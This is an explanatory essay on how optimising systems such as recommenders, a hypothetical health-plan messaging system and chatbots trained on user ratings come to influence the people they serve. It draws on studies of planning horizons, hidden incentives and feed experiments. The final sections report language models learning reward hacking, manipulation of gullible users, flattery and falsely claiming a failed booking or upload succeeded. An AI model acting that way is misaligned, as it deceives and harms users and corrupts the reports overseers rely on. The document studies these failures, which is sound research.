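According to *Performative Prediction* (2023), a survey of this research, an investigator can find a lower bound on a firm's power by estimating the causal effect of any one action the firm could take. Hardt and colleagues did this with existing data on search advertising. Moving an advertisement from the second slot to the first added 0.0048 clicks per showing, an increase of about 21%.

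In *An engine not a camera*, Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt (2024) ran an experiment with a browser extension they wrote to rearrange the search results page before the user saw it. For each new search, the extension chose at random between the usual page and several altered ones, which swapped results or hid the advertisements and shopping boxes. This took about 40 milliseconds, a delay too short for people to notice. Between September 2023 and January 2024, they collected 56,971 clicks from 85 participants and kept 45,625 of those clicks after cleaning the data. Almost 99% were on Google and the rest on Bing.

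| Change to the Google page | Share of its clicks that the top result loses |
|---|---|
| Moving it down one place | 44% (from 43% of all clicks to 24%) |
| Moving it down two places | More than 50% |
| Adding advertisements and a shopping box | 44% |
| Adding both and moving it down one place | 66% |

The last two rows come only from searches where Google would normally show a shopping box, which made up 3.2% of the data. In every arrangement, the result in first place got the most clicks on average. Google's own first choice got more clicks in that position than other results did when placed there, so relevance mattered as well as position.

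The random assignment makes this good evidence that the order of results changes what people click. The researchers approached participants personally or by email, so the exact percentages may not hold for everyone, although Mendler-Dünner and colleagues note that the European Commission had reported a similar effect in Britain for a drop of two places. The experiment measured clicks, not opinions. If someone clicks on a different shop because it is at the top, the ranking has influenced her in the sense used here, because it changed what she did, but her opinions may be the same as before.

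A health plan could run the same experiment on its options page by randomly listing physiotherapy or surgery first and counting what members choose. Like the search experiment, this would assume that one person's page does not affect another's choice, and members who discuss their options in a waiting room would violate that assumption.

### When to expect influence

The diagrams and the measure of power together suggest four things to check before giving a system a narrow objective.

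1. Does a path run from the system's actions through people to the score? Anyone who can draw the diagram can check this, but it should include people the system never contacts, such as a surgeon who gives up on a form. If there is no path, any influence is a side effect. How far ahead the score counts costs also determines which paths reach it.

2. Does the system have enough power to move those people? A randomised comparison on a small group gives a lower bound. Personalised messages and members who can't easily leave are both reasons to expect more.

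3. Does changing people gain more than the other means available? The plan's messages save more than the exercise programme, but if the programme cost $3 per member instead of $60, it would come out $2 ahead and the system would choose it. This protects members only where the system has to choose between the two, however. If it can do both, it will send the messages as well, because they still save more than they cost.

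4. Will the system receive feedback that reveals the gain? Suppose the plan's software learns only from old records, and no member in those records ever received a discouraging message. It then has little chance of discovering that such messages save money. An A/B test would reveal the saving within months, and a planner might predict it without any test if its model of members were good enough.

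## How the planning horizon changes the incentive

The planning horizon is how far ahead the consequences of an action count towards the score. If the care-cost system's score covers only the current month, a message that starts to save money next month counts only as an expense. If the score covers a year, the same message may save several times what it costs. Designers can choose the horizon, so it seems a convenient way to control influence.

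### A model in which people change

Engineers usually describe a system that acts in steps as a Markov decision process. At each step the system observes the state of the world, chooses an action and receives a reward set by a function that never changes. The world then moves to a new state, with probabilities that depend on the old state and the action. The best policy, or rule for choosing actions, has the highest expected total reward over H steps, where H is the horizon.

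Carroll and colleagues drop this last assumption. Their dynamic-reward Markov decision process has five parts:

- S, the possible states of the world outside the person
- Θ, the person's possible cognitive states, which include anything that affects how she evaluates the system's actions, such as preferences, beliefs and emotions
- A, the actions open to the system
- T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a), the probability that action a leads to the new state s′ and the new cognitive state θ′
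- R_θ(s, a, s′), the value that a person in cognitive state θ gives to that step

An action can therefore change the person who evaluates it, and someone has to decide which of her evaluations count. Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible answers. The one closest to current recommender systems is real-time reward, which has the person evaluate each step as she is at that moment:

U_RT = R_θ₀(s₀, a₀, s₁) + R_θ₁(s₁, a₁, s₂) + … , for H steps

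A recommender trained on clicks maximises something like this, because each click reflects the user's state of mind at the time. The care-cost system is scored on bills, but members' beliefs affect bills much as users' beliefs affect clicks, so the same reasoning about horizons applies.

The model also makes the inaction baseline precise. Let ξ^θ be the sequence of cognitive states that a person goes through, and let π₀ be the policy of doing nothing. A policy π influences her if it changes the probabilities of these sequences:

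P(ξ^θ | π) ≠ P(ξ^θ | π₀)

A score creates an incentive to influence her if this inequality holds for every policy that maximises the score. If even one of those policies leaves her as she would have been, there is no incentive in this sense.

This definition is wider than the path criterion because it includes side effects. If every optimal policy annoys Ruth, her annoyance counts even if it doesn't improve the score.

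The definition doesn't depend on the size of the effect, so a bad mood that lasts an afternoon counts as influence, as does a lifelong distrust of surgeons. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes a graded measure, which is the distance between a person's expected preferences under the system and under a baseline policy at each step, summed over the horizon. Designers could then limit both the distance at any one step and the total.

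### Bob and the conspiracy theories

In the main example from Carroll and colleagues, a system can either show conspiracy content to a man called Bob or do nothing. The content turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and he stays one for as long as the system keeps showing it. If it stops, he returns to his original outlook.

Before his conversion, Bob gives −100 to a step with conspiracy content and +10 to a step without it. Afterwards, he gives +100 to a step with it and −100 to a step without it.

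| Horizon | Always show conspiracy content | Do nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 step | −100 | 10 |
| 2 steps | 0 | 20 |
| 3 steps | 100 | 30 |
| 4 steps | 200 | 40 |

The first push scores 110 points less than doing nothing, and each later push scores 90 points more. It takes two later pushes to make up the loss, so influence gives a higher total than doing nothing from the third step onward.

Many systems have no fixed final step and discount later rewards so that they count for less. A reward t steps away is multiplied by γᵗ, where γ is a number between 0 and 1. *A Comprehensive Review on Harnessing Large Language Models* (2025), which covers recommender systems, describes long-term value this way. With Bob's numbers, always showing the content beats doing nothing if γ is above 0.55.

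A defender of real-time reward could argue that, if these numbers are right, the system should convert Bob, since he will spend most of his time pleased with what he sees. Carroll and colleagues answer that this assumes the original and converted Bobs rate things on a common scale. The original Bob could give the first push a much lower rating to try to protect himself, but the converted Bob could then raise his own ratings, and neither would have a reason to stop.

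Another example from the same paper shows the problem with adding up ratings more clearly. A person in her usual state gives 5 to a step in which the system leaves her alone and 0 to one in which it acts on her. In her altered state, she gives 25 and 20. Over two steps, acting on her once, which alters her state, and then leaving her alone scores 0 + 25 = 25, while leaving her alone throughout scores 10. The system gains by making her a more generous rater, even though in both states she would prefer to be left alone.

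Bob's numbers also fit a case that many people would view more kindly. An AI personal trainer can nudge Diana to exercise when she is tired and scrolling on her phone. She hates the nudges while she is tired but is glad of them once she has more energy. Carroll and colleagues conclude that the mathematical structure may not be enough to determine which influence is acceptable. This also limits the use of the horizon as a control, since a two-step horizon would protect Bob from the conspiracy theories but also stop the trainer from helping Diana.

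### A theorem about long horizons

Bob's example depends on particular numbers. Theorem 1 in Carroll and colleagues' paper gives a more general condition under which a long enough horizon always creates an incentive to influence people.

The theorem covers a finite model in which the person has two cognitive states, an original one, θ_N, and an influenced one, θ_I. Every action has only one possible outcome. The person moves from θ_N to θ_I only if the system takes a particular action in a state it can reach, and she can never go back.

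Let r̄(π, s, θ) be the average real-time reward per step that policy π earns in the long run, starting from state s and cognitive state θ. Let s₀ be the starting state and s_I the state just after the influencing action. Suppose that for some policy π and some ε greater than zero,

r̄(π, s_I, θ_I) − max r̄(π′, s₀, θ_N) > ε

where the maximum is over all policies π′ that never influence the person. Then, for a sufficiently long horizon, every policy that maximises real-time reward influences her.

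If the system can get more reward per step in the long run from the changed person than it ever could from the unchanged one, then changing the person yields more total reward if the planning horizon is long enough. The proof relies on the fact that reaching the influencing action takes a limited number of steps, so the system can lose only a limited amount of reward along the way. The extra reward afterwards keeps accumulating and eventually exceeds that loss.

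The theorem's restrictions are severe, because people have many frames of mind, react unpredictably and often change back. The theorem doesn't cover Bob, because he recovers whenever the system does nothing. Influencing him still serves the system's objective, since the system can keep him converted by continuing to show him the content.

The condition also requires the gain to last indefinitely. For example, a health plan stops gaining from a member's reluctance to see doctors once she moves to another insurer. The theorem also does not imply that short horizons are safe, because it gives a sufficient condition for influence, not a necessary one.

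### What a longer horizon changes

Researchers had disagreed about whether short horizons prevent influence or cause it. Carroll and colleagues reconcile the two views by separating three effects of a longer horizon.

A longer horizon makes more kinds of influence possible. If it takes six messages to wear down Ruth's trust in her surgeon, a system that trains on three-message episodes can't complete the process, so it can't learn that the process works. The same limit applies to good influence, such as teaching her a set of exercises that takes six lessons.

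A longer horizon also rewards slow influence. The three-message system might be able to create a doubt that lowers spending a year later, but this would not improve its score if scoring ended after a month. Bob's conversion follows this pattern because it is possible at the first step but beneficial only from the third.

The remaining effect works in the opposite direction, because a longer horizon brings delayed costs into the score. In another of their examples, a system can show a user ordinary news or clickbait. Clickbait gets a better immediate response, but it disillusions the user with the recommendations, which lowers later rewards. The system shows clickbait if its horizon is one step, because the drop comes too late to count, and news if its horizon is two or more steps.

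Clickbait is thus a kind of influence that is rewarded at the shortest possible horizon. The horizon also affects the choice between the health plan's $5 messages and its $60 exercise programme. If their savings arrive evenly over the year, each saves about $11 a month. Over a single month the messages gain about $6 and the programme loses about $49, so an optimiser with a one-month horizon would keep the messages and reject the programme. The programme needs six months to recover its cost.

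Large changes can also build up slowly under a short horizon. *Constructive Alignment* gives the example of a recommender that optimises for immediate enjoyment and shows more and more short, fast videos, which may shorten people's attention spans over time. The system doesn't have to plan this, since each video only has to be enjoyable when it appears. Developers can also believe a system is short-sighted when its training in fact rewards long-term effects.

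### Longer horizons in practice

Recommender developers have practical reasons to lengthen the planning horizon. *A Comprehensive Review on Harnessing Large Language Models* reports that systems optimised only for clicks or viewing time often damage users' satisfaction and trust, and make them less likely to stay. Carroll and colleagues, citing a 2019 case study, report that YouTube successfully tested longer horizons as a way to reduce clickbait.

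However, delayed harms are hard to learn from. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026) points out that data on whether users stay are sparse and arrive late, so it is hard to tell which recommendation made a user stay or leave. Its method trains on signals that appear sooner and more often, including negative reactions in a user's subsequent activity. This may well detect resentment of clickbait, but it is less likely to detect a habit that users regret and keep up anyway, because those users stay too.

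Carroll and colleagues describe a hypothetical case in which a longer planning horizon removes the recommender's incentive to show clickbait but lets it learn how to make users addicted. They leave open whether real recommenders find harmful long-term strategies.

Whether influencing people lowers an optimiser's later score depends partly on how they respond. *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (2025) models users who respond to a drift in their opinions by clicking less and eventually stop clicking. Their opinions drift less than those of passive users. A recommender scored on clicks over a long period would score lower if it influenced such people. People who don't notice the drift or can't withdraw are less protected. Ruth, for example, can stop opening the plan's messages, but she still needs its approval for her operation.

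Whether the scoring period has a fixed end matters as well as its length. In the clickbait example, a system scored over exactly ten steps does best by showing news nine times and then clickbait once, at the last step, when there are no later rewards to lose. A system that always looks ten steps ahead never reaches a last step, so it keeps showing news.

If a health plan scores its software by calendar year, the software could delay a scan each December to keep the cost out of that year's total. Any resulting emergency in January would count towards the next year. A rolling twelve-month score would include the emergency.

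### A campaign against clinic visits

Suppose the plan's software can run a campaign of letters and phone calls that discourages clinic visits. The campaign costs $40 per member in month 1 and saves $10 a month from month 2. But one in every hundred discouraged members has a condition that gets worse without treatment and leads to a $20,000 emergency in month 18, which is an expected cost of $200 per member.

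| Months counted in the score | Campaign cost | Savings on visits | Emergency cost | Net result per member |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $40 | $0 | $0 | −$40 |
| 5 | $40 | $40 | $0 | $0 |
| 12 | $40 | $110 | $0 | +$70 |
| 17 | $40 | $160 | $0 | +$120 |
| 18 | $40 | $170 | $200 | −$70 |
| 24 | $40 | $230 | $200 | −$10 |
| 36 | $40 | $350 | $200 | +$110 |

The campaign breaks even at month 5 and gains $70 over a year. Extending the planning horizon from 12 months to 24 would turn that gain into a $10 loss, so the software would have no reason to run the campaign. This safety margin is thin, because the campaign would gain $10 over 24 months if the expected emergency cost were $180.

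At 36 months the campaign is profitable again, if the savings continue and there are no further emergencies. If the $200 cost recurred every 18 months, it would average about $11 a month against savings of $10, and the campaign would lose money over a long enough horizon. Theorem 1 compares long-run averages in the same way.

Carroll and colleagues construct a similar reversal. In their example, the system can't change the person within one step. It can influence her at longer horizons, but it has an incentive to do so only at horizons of 6 to 15 steps, not at 2 to 5 or from 16 onwards. They also build a case in which the incentive appears or disappears with every extra step, though they consider repeated flips very unlikely in practice.

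### What decides a particular case

Neither a short nor a long planning horizon reliably removes the incentive to influence people. To judge a given system, its designers need to know how long the influence takes, what it costs at the start, how much it earns per month afterwards and how long the change in people lasts. The campaign costs $40 and saves $10 a month, so it needs four months of savings to break even. If discouraged members went back to their old habits after three months, it would never break even, however long the horizon.

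The designers also need to know when any harm will lead to costs, and who will pay them. Suppose 40% of members move to another insurer after month 12. The plan loses the savings it would have made on them in months 13 to 24, but it also avoids paying for their emergencies in month 18. Per original member, it saves $110 in the first year and $72 in the second, and pays $120 for emergencies and $40 for the campaign. It therefore gains $22 over the 24 months, whereas it would lose $10 if everyone stayed. With these figures, the campaign saves the plan money over 24 months whenever more than one member in eight leaves after month 12.

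Some harm, such as the pain Ruth puts up with at home, never leads to a later bill, so the score leaves it out however long the planning horizon is.

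## How training and selection find influence nobody planned

A health plan's messaging software could gradually wear down a member's trust in her surgeon. The plan could try to prevent such slow influence by scoring each message only on that month's spending. But this can fail if the plan also runs several versions of the software and keeps the one with the lowest spending, because that version's spending may be lowest due to slow effects that were not scored in its training.

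In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) produced this kind of failure in simulations. They trained systems to respond only to immediate reward, then added a process that selected among them. The selected systems often gave up immediate reward to change their surroundings in ways that raised their later scores.

### Incentives that are present, revealed or pursued

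In Krueger and colleagues' terms, an incentive for a behaviour is present if the behaviour would raise the score. Training reveals the incentive if a learner (a model in training) with enough capacity and experience would come to behave that way more often than chance. Otherwise the incentive stays hidden. A learner pursues the incentive if it does behave that way.

The care-cost system's incentive to make Ruth doubt her surgeon may appear only when versions are compared over a year rather than scored monthly. Even then, the versions may not pursue it, because the spending data may be too noisy or other savings may be larger.

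Krueger and colleagues focus on auto-induced distributional shift, a change in a system's inputs caused by its own outputs. A recommender's inputs include who visits and what they click on. A news site that publishes inflammatory articles may attract people with extreme views and drive moderates away, which changes the audience without changing anyone's mind. It may also make its existing readers want different articles. Either change can make clicks easier to predict.

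Both kinds of shift could also happen in a health plan. If its paperwork drives members with expensive illnesses to another insurer, average spending falls, even though the members who stay are as willing to seek care as before.

Some systems are built to cause these shifts. A collision warning makes a driver brake, so the crash it predicted doesn't happen. Other shifts are dangerous. Krueger and colleagues cite a model that predicted lower risk for pneumonia patients with asthma than for other pneumonia patients. Their risk was lower because doctors had treated them more aggressively. A hospital that treated them less aggressively because of the model's prediction would remove the care that had kept them safe.

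### Tests on systems too simple to plan

Krueger and colleagues built two small tests in which a learner can raise its later scores by changing its surroundings, although its designers want it to consider only the present.

In the prediction task, the learner predicts two random numbers in each round. Both average zero, so the best prediction for any single round is zero for both. But if the learner predicts more than 0.5 for the second number, the first number will be exactly zero in the next round. A prediction just above 0.5 adds about 0.25 to the expected squared error in the current round and removes σ², the usual variance of the first number, from the expected squared error in the next. Over many rounds, this lowers the total expected error if σ² is more than 0.25. A learner fails the test to the extent that it makes such predictions.

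The other test is a prisoner's dilemma that the learner plays against its own previous move. Its reward depends on both moves:

| Previous move | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −½ | −1 |
| Cooperated | ½ | 0 |

Cooperating lowers the current reward by half a point and raises the next round's reward by one point. A learner that always cooperates gets 0 per round, while one that always defects gets −½. But the designers want a learner that maximises only the current reward, so cooperation counts as failure. Cooperating corresponds to sending a message that saves the health plan no money this month but makes members less likely to seek care next month.

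Ordinary training passed both tests almost every time. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which runs many learners side by side, each training as usual in an inner loop. After a set number of steps, called the interval, an outer loop scores the learners, replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%, and makes small random changes to settings such as the learning rate. In these tests, the outer loop scored each learner only on the last step of the interval.

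With large populations, learners often failed both tests. Shorter intervals also raised the failure rate, because the outer loop selected more often. Although Krueger and colleagues had not changed the reward or made the inner loop look ahead, a learner that had cooperated on the step before scoring began the scored step a point better off, so it was more likely to be copied.

Each learner in the prisoner's dilemma is a single number that sets its probability of defecting. It cannot plan or model the next round, so its tendency to invest in the future comes from selection alone.

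Failures occurred even when the interval was a single step, so a longer scoring period cannot be the whole explanation. Krueger and colleagues suggest that the outer loop also favours cooperation because a learner's successive actions are correlated. A learner that cooperates now has probably just cooperated, so habitual cooperators tend to score better than habitual defectors in any single round. To separate the two explanations, they replaced population-based training with an outer loop that maximised total reward over the interval. This loop produced cooperation only when the interval was longer than one step.

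They tested the effect of correlation between successive moves using Q-learning, a trial-and-error method, without any outer loop. If the previous move were equally often cooperation or defection, defecting would average 0 and cooperating −½, so the learner would favour defecting. But a learner that usually repeats the move it rates higher mostly defects after defecting, which earns −½, and cooperates after cooperating, which earns 0. Its estimates for the two moves can then become almost equal, and it may keep cooperating.

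Three of the first five Q-learning runs failed in this way, cooperating in 80–90% of rounds, as did 10 of the full set of 30, which includes those five. These failures occurred only when Krueger and colleagues started each learner with a cooperative previous move and an invented memory of getting a reward of −½ for defecting. Without such a start, Q-learning always learned to defect. These failures are therefore much weaker evidence than those under population-based training.

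### Swapping environments

Krueger and colleagues propose a remedy called context swapping, which moves learners between copies of the environment during training. If a learner cooperates in one copy and is then moved to another, the next learner in the first copy gets the benefit. Cooperation therefore no longer gives a learner an advantage over its rivals.

This brought cooperation down to nearly the level of ordinary training in both tests. It worked less well with small populations and short intervals. With ten learners and an interval of one step, cooperation still occurred up to 20% of the time.

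Krueger and colleagues then tried the same methods in a simulated news recommender with ten types of user and ten types of article. At each step a user arrives, the recommender puts one type of article in the top position, and the user clicks on something. Users interested in the top article become more likely to return. Seeing an article on a topic also always increases a user's interest in that topic. Both effects are built into the simulation, so some shift occurs whatever the training method.

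The researchers compared 20 trials with and without population-based training, which selected recommenders for how accurately they predicted clicks. Each trial used 20 recommenders. Selection made accuracy rise faster, but it also made the mix of users and their interests change faster, and interests ended up further from where they began. At the same level of accuracy, selection produced more change than ordinary training only when accuracy was above about 60%, and less change below that.

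Context swapping did not noticeably reduce the shift in the recommender. In the small tests, where it succeeded, every copy of the environment works the same way. The simulated audiences grow apart, so a recommender that has learned to serve one audience may be badly suited to the next. Real groups of users also differ, so the success in the small tests does not outweigh the concern raised by the failure in the recommender.

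### A/B tests as an outer loop

An A/B test can act as an outer loop because it scores several versions and keeps the best. Suppose the health plan tests two monthly letters. Letter A tells members about a free nurse helpline and saves $6 per member in the month it arrives. Letter B raises doubts about specialists and saves nothing that month but $10 per member the next. Software that counts only the current month's savings would choose letter A.

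The staff run the test for three months and compare spending in the third. If each member keeps the same letter throughout, the group with letter B benefits from the doubts raised in month two, so letter B wins. If the staff instead reshuffle members between two equal groups each month, half of each group in month three will have had letter B the month before, so both groups share its delayed savings equally.

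| How the plan assigns members | Saving with letter A in month 3 | Saving with letter B in month 3 | Letter kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same letter for three months | $6 | $10 | B |
| Random reshuffle each month | $11 | $5 | A |

The reshuffle is a form of context swapping. It stops the test from rewarding letter B's delayed effect, but the members who get letter B still suffer that effect during the test. The reshuffle would also hide good delayed effects, such as those of the exercise programme.

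Krueger and colleagues tested population-based training, not A/B tests, so their results apply to A/B tests only to the extent that the two methods are alike. Companies usually compare fewer versions, and less often, which should make selection weaker. But they may have millions of users, which makes small differences easier to detect. The same reasoning applies when companies A/B test chatbots.

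### Feedback while a system is running

Influence can also build up without any further training or selection. Suppose the plan asks a language model to write a message every week. Each time, it gives the model last week's message and the number of requests for surgery that followed, and tells it to bring that number down. If a mild message has no effect, the model may write a more alarming one. If requests then fall, it may write another in the same style, or go further.

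Researchers call this in-context reward hacking. The model uses the feedback in its context, the text it receives with each request, to raise its score in a way that causes harm the score doesn't measure. Its parameters don't change. A safety check on single messages could easily miss the problem because it would never show the model the results of its previous attempts.

### What simulated recommenders learn

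Developers can also train a recommender directly on long-run engagement, which gives the inner loop itself an incentive to change users. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) simulated recommenders trained this way. The simulated users made more predictable choices when they had certain preferences, so a recommender could get more engagement from users with those preferences. These users also tended to drift towards preferences that they expected the recommender to satisfy.

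A recommender trained for long-run engagement pushed most users into one narrow region, and a short-sighted one pushed them the same way, but less strongly. Carroll and colleagues then used three sets of preferences to rate the items users chose: those the users had at the time, those they started with, and those they would have developed under random recommendations, which serve as a rough inaction baseline.

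| Recommender | Rated by preferences at the time | Rated by initial preferences | Rated by preferences under random recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-run | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long-run with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long-run recommender got 31% more engagement than the short-sighted one, and would have ranked first of the three on engagement alone. But users with their original preferences would have got nothing from its recommendations, and users who had been given random recommendations instead would have disliked them.

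The penalty gives the recommender credit for items that suit all three sets of preferences. It removed most of the unwanted shift, but also lost about 30% of the long-run recommender's engagement. Carroll and colleagues call the loss slight, but a company that depends on engagement might disagree.

To use such a penalty before deployment, a company would have to predict how users would change. Carroll and colleagues trained a model on records of simulated users' past choices, and it correctly ranked the long-run recommenders with and without the penalty. But it overestimated the total across the three ratings for the one without the penalty, at 8.91 when the true total was 6.33. Real users would be harder to model. Carroll and colleagues also say they set up the simulation so that a long-run recommender would act on its incentive.

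Kasirzadeh and Evans simulated a recommender that polarised left-wing and right-wing users, although it gained little by doing so. A simple rule earned similar rewards by recommending at random for the first third of the episode and then sticking with whichever source had done best. Yet the recommender learned to polarise users each time the researchers retrained it, and it used the same strategy on simulated users who had not been in its training. Training may therefore not find a harmless policy even when one exists that scores about as well.

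Kasirzadeh and Evans point out that Krueger and colleagues did not use the deep reinforcement learning found in recent recommenders. Kasirzadeh and Evans did not use it either, choosing a simpler form of Q-learning because it provably converges on the best policy for the problem.

### Russell's claim about clicks

The computer scientist Stuart Russell has argued that social media algorithms already do what these simulations show. In his 2019 book *Human Compatible*, he wrote that algorithms designed to maximise clicks learn to change users' preferences so that their clicks become more predictable. People with extreme political views tend to be more predictable, so on this account the algorithms push people towards extremes. Russell named the resurgence of fascism as one consequence.

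There are good reasons to doubt that the mechanism operated at this scale. A recommender can gain a lot immediately by finding out what a user already likes. The gain from making her slightly more predictable is smaller and comes later, so noise may hide it. Traditional recommenders were also mostly optimised for short-term results, although Carroll and colleagues report growing interest in long-run training, with notable work at YouTube and Meta. And when a user discovers a new channel and watches all its videos, her clicks become more predictable, but perhaps only because she has found something she would always have liked.

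Russell himself co-wrote the 2022 paper with Carroll, which states that nobody had yet measured how much manipulative influence on preferences occurs in practice.

His claim has several parts, which need different evidence. A feed has to change what people see, and this has to change what they want, not just what they click on that day. Their new preferences have to be easier to predict than their old ones. The algorithm also has to favour posts because they have this effect, rather than cause it by accident. Field experiments have mostly tested how changes to a feed affect what people see, do and think.

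### Experiments on real feeds

During the 2020 US election, academics working with Meta replaced the algorithmic feeds of some Facebook and Instagram users with chronological ones. In related experiments, users saw fewer reshared posts or fewer posts from like-minded sources. None of these changes had a detectable effect on polarisation.

Other researchers have since run experiments without the platforms' cooperation. In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) used a browser extension to rearrange the X feeds of 1,256 Americans for a week, after three days without changes. A language model identified posts that expressed at least four of eight attitudes, including hostility to the other party and support for undemocratic practices. The extension moved these posts down the feed for some users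 and added more of them for others.

In *The political effects of X’s feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned X users to the platform's own algorithmic feed or its chronological feed for seven weeks in the summer of 2023, and 4,965 completed the final survey. Some participants had previously used the chronological feed and others the algorithmic one, so the experiment could measure the effects of switching the algorithm on and of switching it off.

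The longest experiment, reported in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026), ran for six months around the 2024 US election. It tested five alternative ranking methods on Facebook, Reddit and X with 9,386 participants. Some methods promoted posts that showed compassion or careful reasoning, and another added news from a range of credible sources.

All these studies measured affective polarisation, which is hostility towards the opposing party. They often asked people to rate their feelings about a party or its supporters from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm).

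| Change to the feed | What people saw | What people did | What people thought or felt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta: algorithm off | Substantially different political content | Engaged less | No detectable change in political attitudes or polarisation |
| Piccardi and colleagues: fewer hostile posts | 91% less exposure | No significant change | 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party |
| Piccardi and colleagues: more hostile posts | 23% more exposure | No significant change | 2.5 degrees colder towards the other party |
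| Gauthier and colleagues: algorithm on | More conservative posts, fewer from traditional media | Engaged more and followed more conservative accounts | More conservative views on policy and news, no change in affective polarisation |
| Gauthier and colleagues: algorithm off | The reverse | No significant change | No significant change |
| Stray and colleagues: five new rankings | More constructive, surprising or news posts | Less time on Facebook and Reddit, more on X | Gap between feelings about the two parties 1.5 degrees smaller |

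Exposure, behaviour and opinion can change separately. In the Meta experiment, people saw different posts and used the platforms less, but their political attitudes stayed the same. In the experiment by Piccardi and colleagues, feelings towards the other party changed, while reposts, likes and time on the site did not measurably change. A platform that monitored only engagement would have missed this influence. Most participants missed it too, since 74% said they had noticed no effect of the extension on their experience.

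The results from X also suggest caution about null results. Switching the algorithm on moved an overall index of political opinion by 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction, but switching it off did not move opinions back. Gauthier and colleagues found that the algorithm led people to follow conservative activists, and that people kept following them after it was off, so the chronological feed continued to show those activists' posts. An experiment that only switches an algorithm off therefore cannot measure its full influence against the inaction baseline, because the algorithm may already have changed the participants.

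The asymmetry may also reflect who was using each feed at the start. Only 24% of participants were using the chronological feed, and people who had chosen it may respond differently from those who had kept the default. The random assignment shows that the algorithm affected this group, but not that it would have affected everyone else in the same way.

Some of the measured changes are closer to preferences than others. Anger and sadness rose while people looked at hostile posts, but Piccardi and colleagues found no significant difference in emotions in the survey afterwards. Following an account is a behaviour, although it also affects what people see later. Giving immigration or inflation a higher priority comes closest to a change in what people want. The University of St.Gallen, where one of the X study's researchers works, suggests that opinions on current issues may shift within weeks,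 while deeper political identities take much longer.

The effects on polarisation are small but not trivial. Stray and colleagues compare the 1.5-degree effect they found with an average rise in US affective polarisation of about 0.6 degrees a year. They could change only desktop feeds, and expect a larger effect if a platform changed its ranking for everyone. But participants reported slightly worse experiences with the less polarising feeds.

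The evidence for Russell's claim is mixed. X's algorithm increased engagement and moved political opinions, as his account requires, but it did not detectably increase affective polarisation or change which party people identified with. Piccardi and colleagues found that political posts got more engagement than other posts, but that hostile political posts got no more engagement than moderate ones. Maximising clicks would therefore favour political posts, but not necessarily hostile ones.

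The new rankings also raised time on X by 0.32 minutes a day. If X designed its own ranking to maximise time on the site, that ranking had missed at least one easy gain. This makes it less plausible that the ranking had found a subtle way to gain time by changing its users, though X may have designed it for other goals.

None of these experiments measured whether users became easier to predict. To test that, researchers could randomly assign new users to an algorithmic or chronological feed for several months, then show both groups the same posts and compare how accurately equally well-trained models predict their clicks. If the algorithm's users were more predictable, that could still be a side effect. To find out whether the algorithm had learned to choose posts because they make users more predictable, the researchers would also need to train a second version on data that left out the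 posts' later effects on users, and see whether it chose different posts.

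## Language models rewarded by their users and by sales

A recommender chooses among posts that other people wrote, but a chatbot writes its own replies, so training can shape its influence much more finely. Developers first trained chatbots mainly on the judgements of paid raters. Some now also use ratings from users, usually a thumbs-up or thumbs-down beneath a reply. These ratings are free and come from the customers the developer wants to please, but a reply can get a good rating by misleading or flattering the user.

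In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested what a model learns from users' ratings. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that its developer had already trained to avoid harmful replies. In each round, the model talked to simulated users, played by other language models, which rated the conversations. The researchers then trained the model towards replies with a thumbs-up and away from those with a thumbs-down, and began the next round with the updated model. The conversations started from about 128,000 situations in four settings.

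| Setting | The user's situation | What earns a thumbs-up | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk | Wants to do something harmful, such as take drugs | Support for the plan | To encourage it |
| Booking | Wants a ticket, but the booking tool returns an error that only the model sees | Not hearing about the error | To claim success, or to raise doubts about the trip |
| Advice | Is unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking | Having a good experience after trying it | To leave out the risks |
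| Politics | Asks a question that reveals an opinion | Agreement | To agree strongly, however extreme the opinion |

Before this training, the model behaved well apart from some advice conversations and a tendency to agree with users about politics. Harmful replies became common within a few rounds. The model generated new replies only by random sampling, so it must have produced slightly more agreeable ones by chance before training could reinforce them.

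The settings differ in whether the model's score depends on changing the user. In therapy talk and politics, each conversation ends after one reply, and the user rates that reply by whether it supports what she already wants or thinks. The model can earn a thumbs-up without changing her, so if its encouragement later leads her to take drugs, that is a side effect. In the booking and advice settings, the score depends on a change that the model's words cause in the user. The booking rating depends on her false belief that she has a ticket, and the advice rating depends on her decision to smoke.

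The advice setting is the clearest example of influence but also the least realistic. Williams and colleagues built it so that users who take the harmful action enjoy it and give better ratings afterwards, and they acknowledge that people don't generally behave this way. The booking setting needs the much weaker assumption that people dislike bad news and can't see what the software did.

A health plan could easily create the same situation. Suppose the care-cost system includes a chatbot that trains on members' ratings. Ruth asks it to send her surgeon's form to the approvals team, and the upload fails. She may well give the chatbot a thumbs-down if it reports the failure, but she thanks it if it falsely says the form was sent. In that case nobody reviews her request, because the approvals team never received the form.

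### When only 2% of users reward bad replies

In these first experiments, every user was "gameable", meaning that a model could get positive feedback from them by harmful means. This is implausible for therapy conversations, since many people would rather hear a hard truth than encouragement to relapse. Williams and colleagues therefore divided the therapy users into two groups. The descriptions of gameable users implied that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, while the other users came across as independent and rewarded good advice.

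Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in those users and to give everyone else appropriate advice. Consistent differences between the groups' descriptions were enough for it to do this, even without an explicit hint that someone was gullible.

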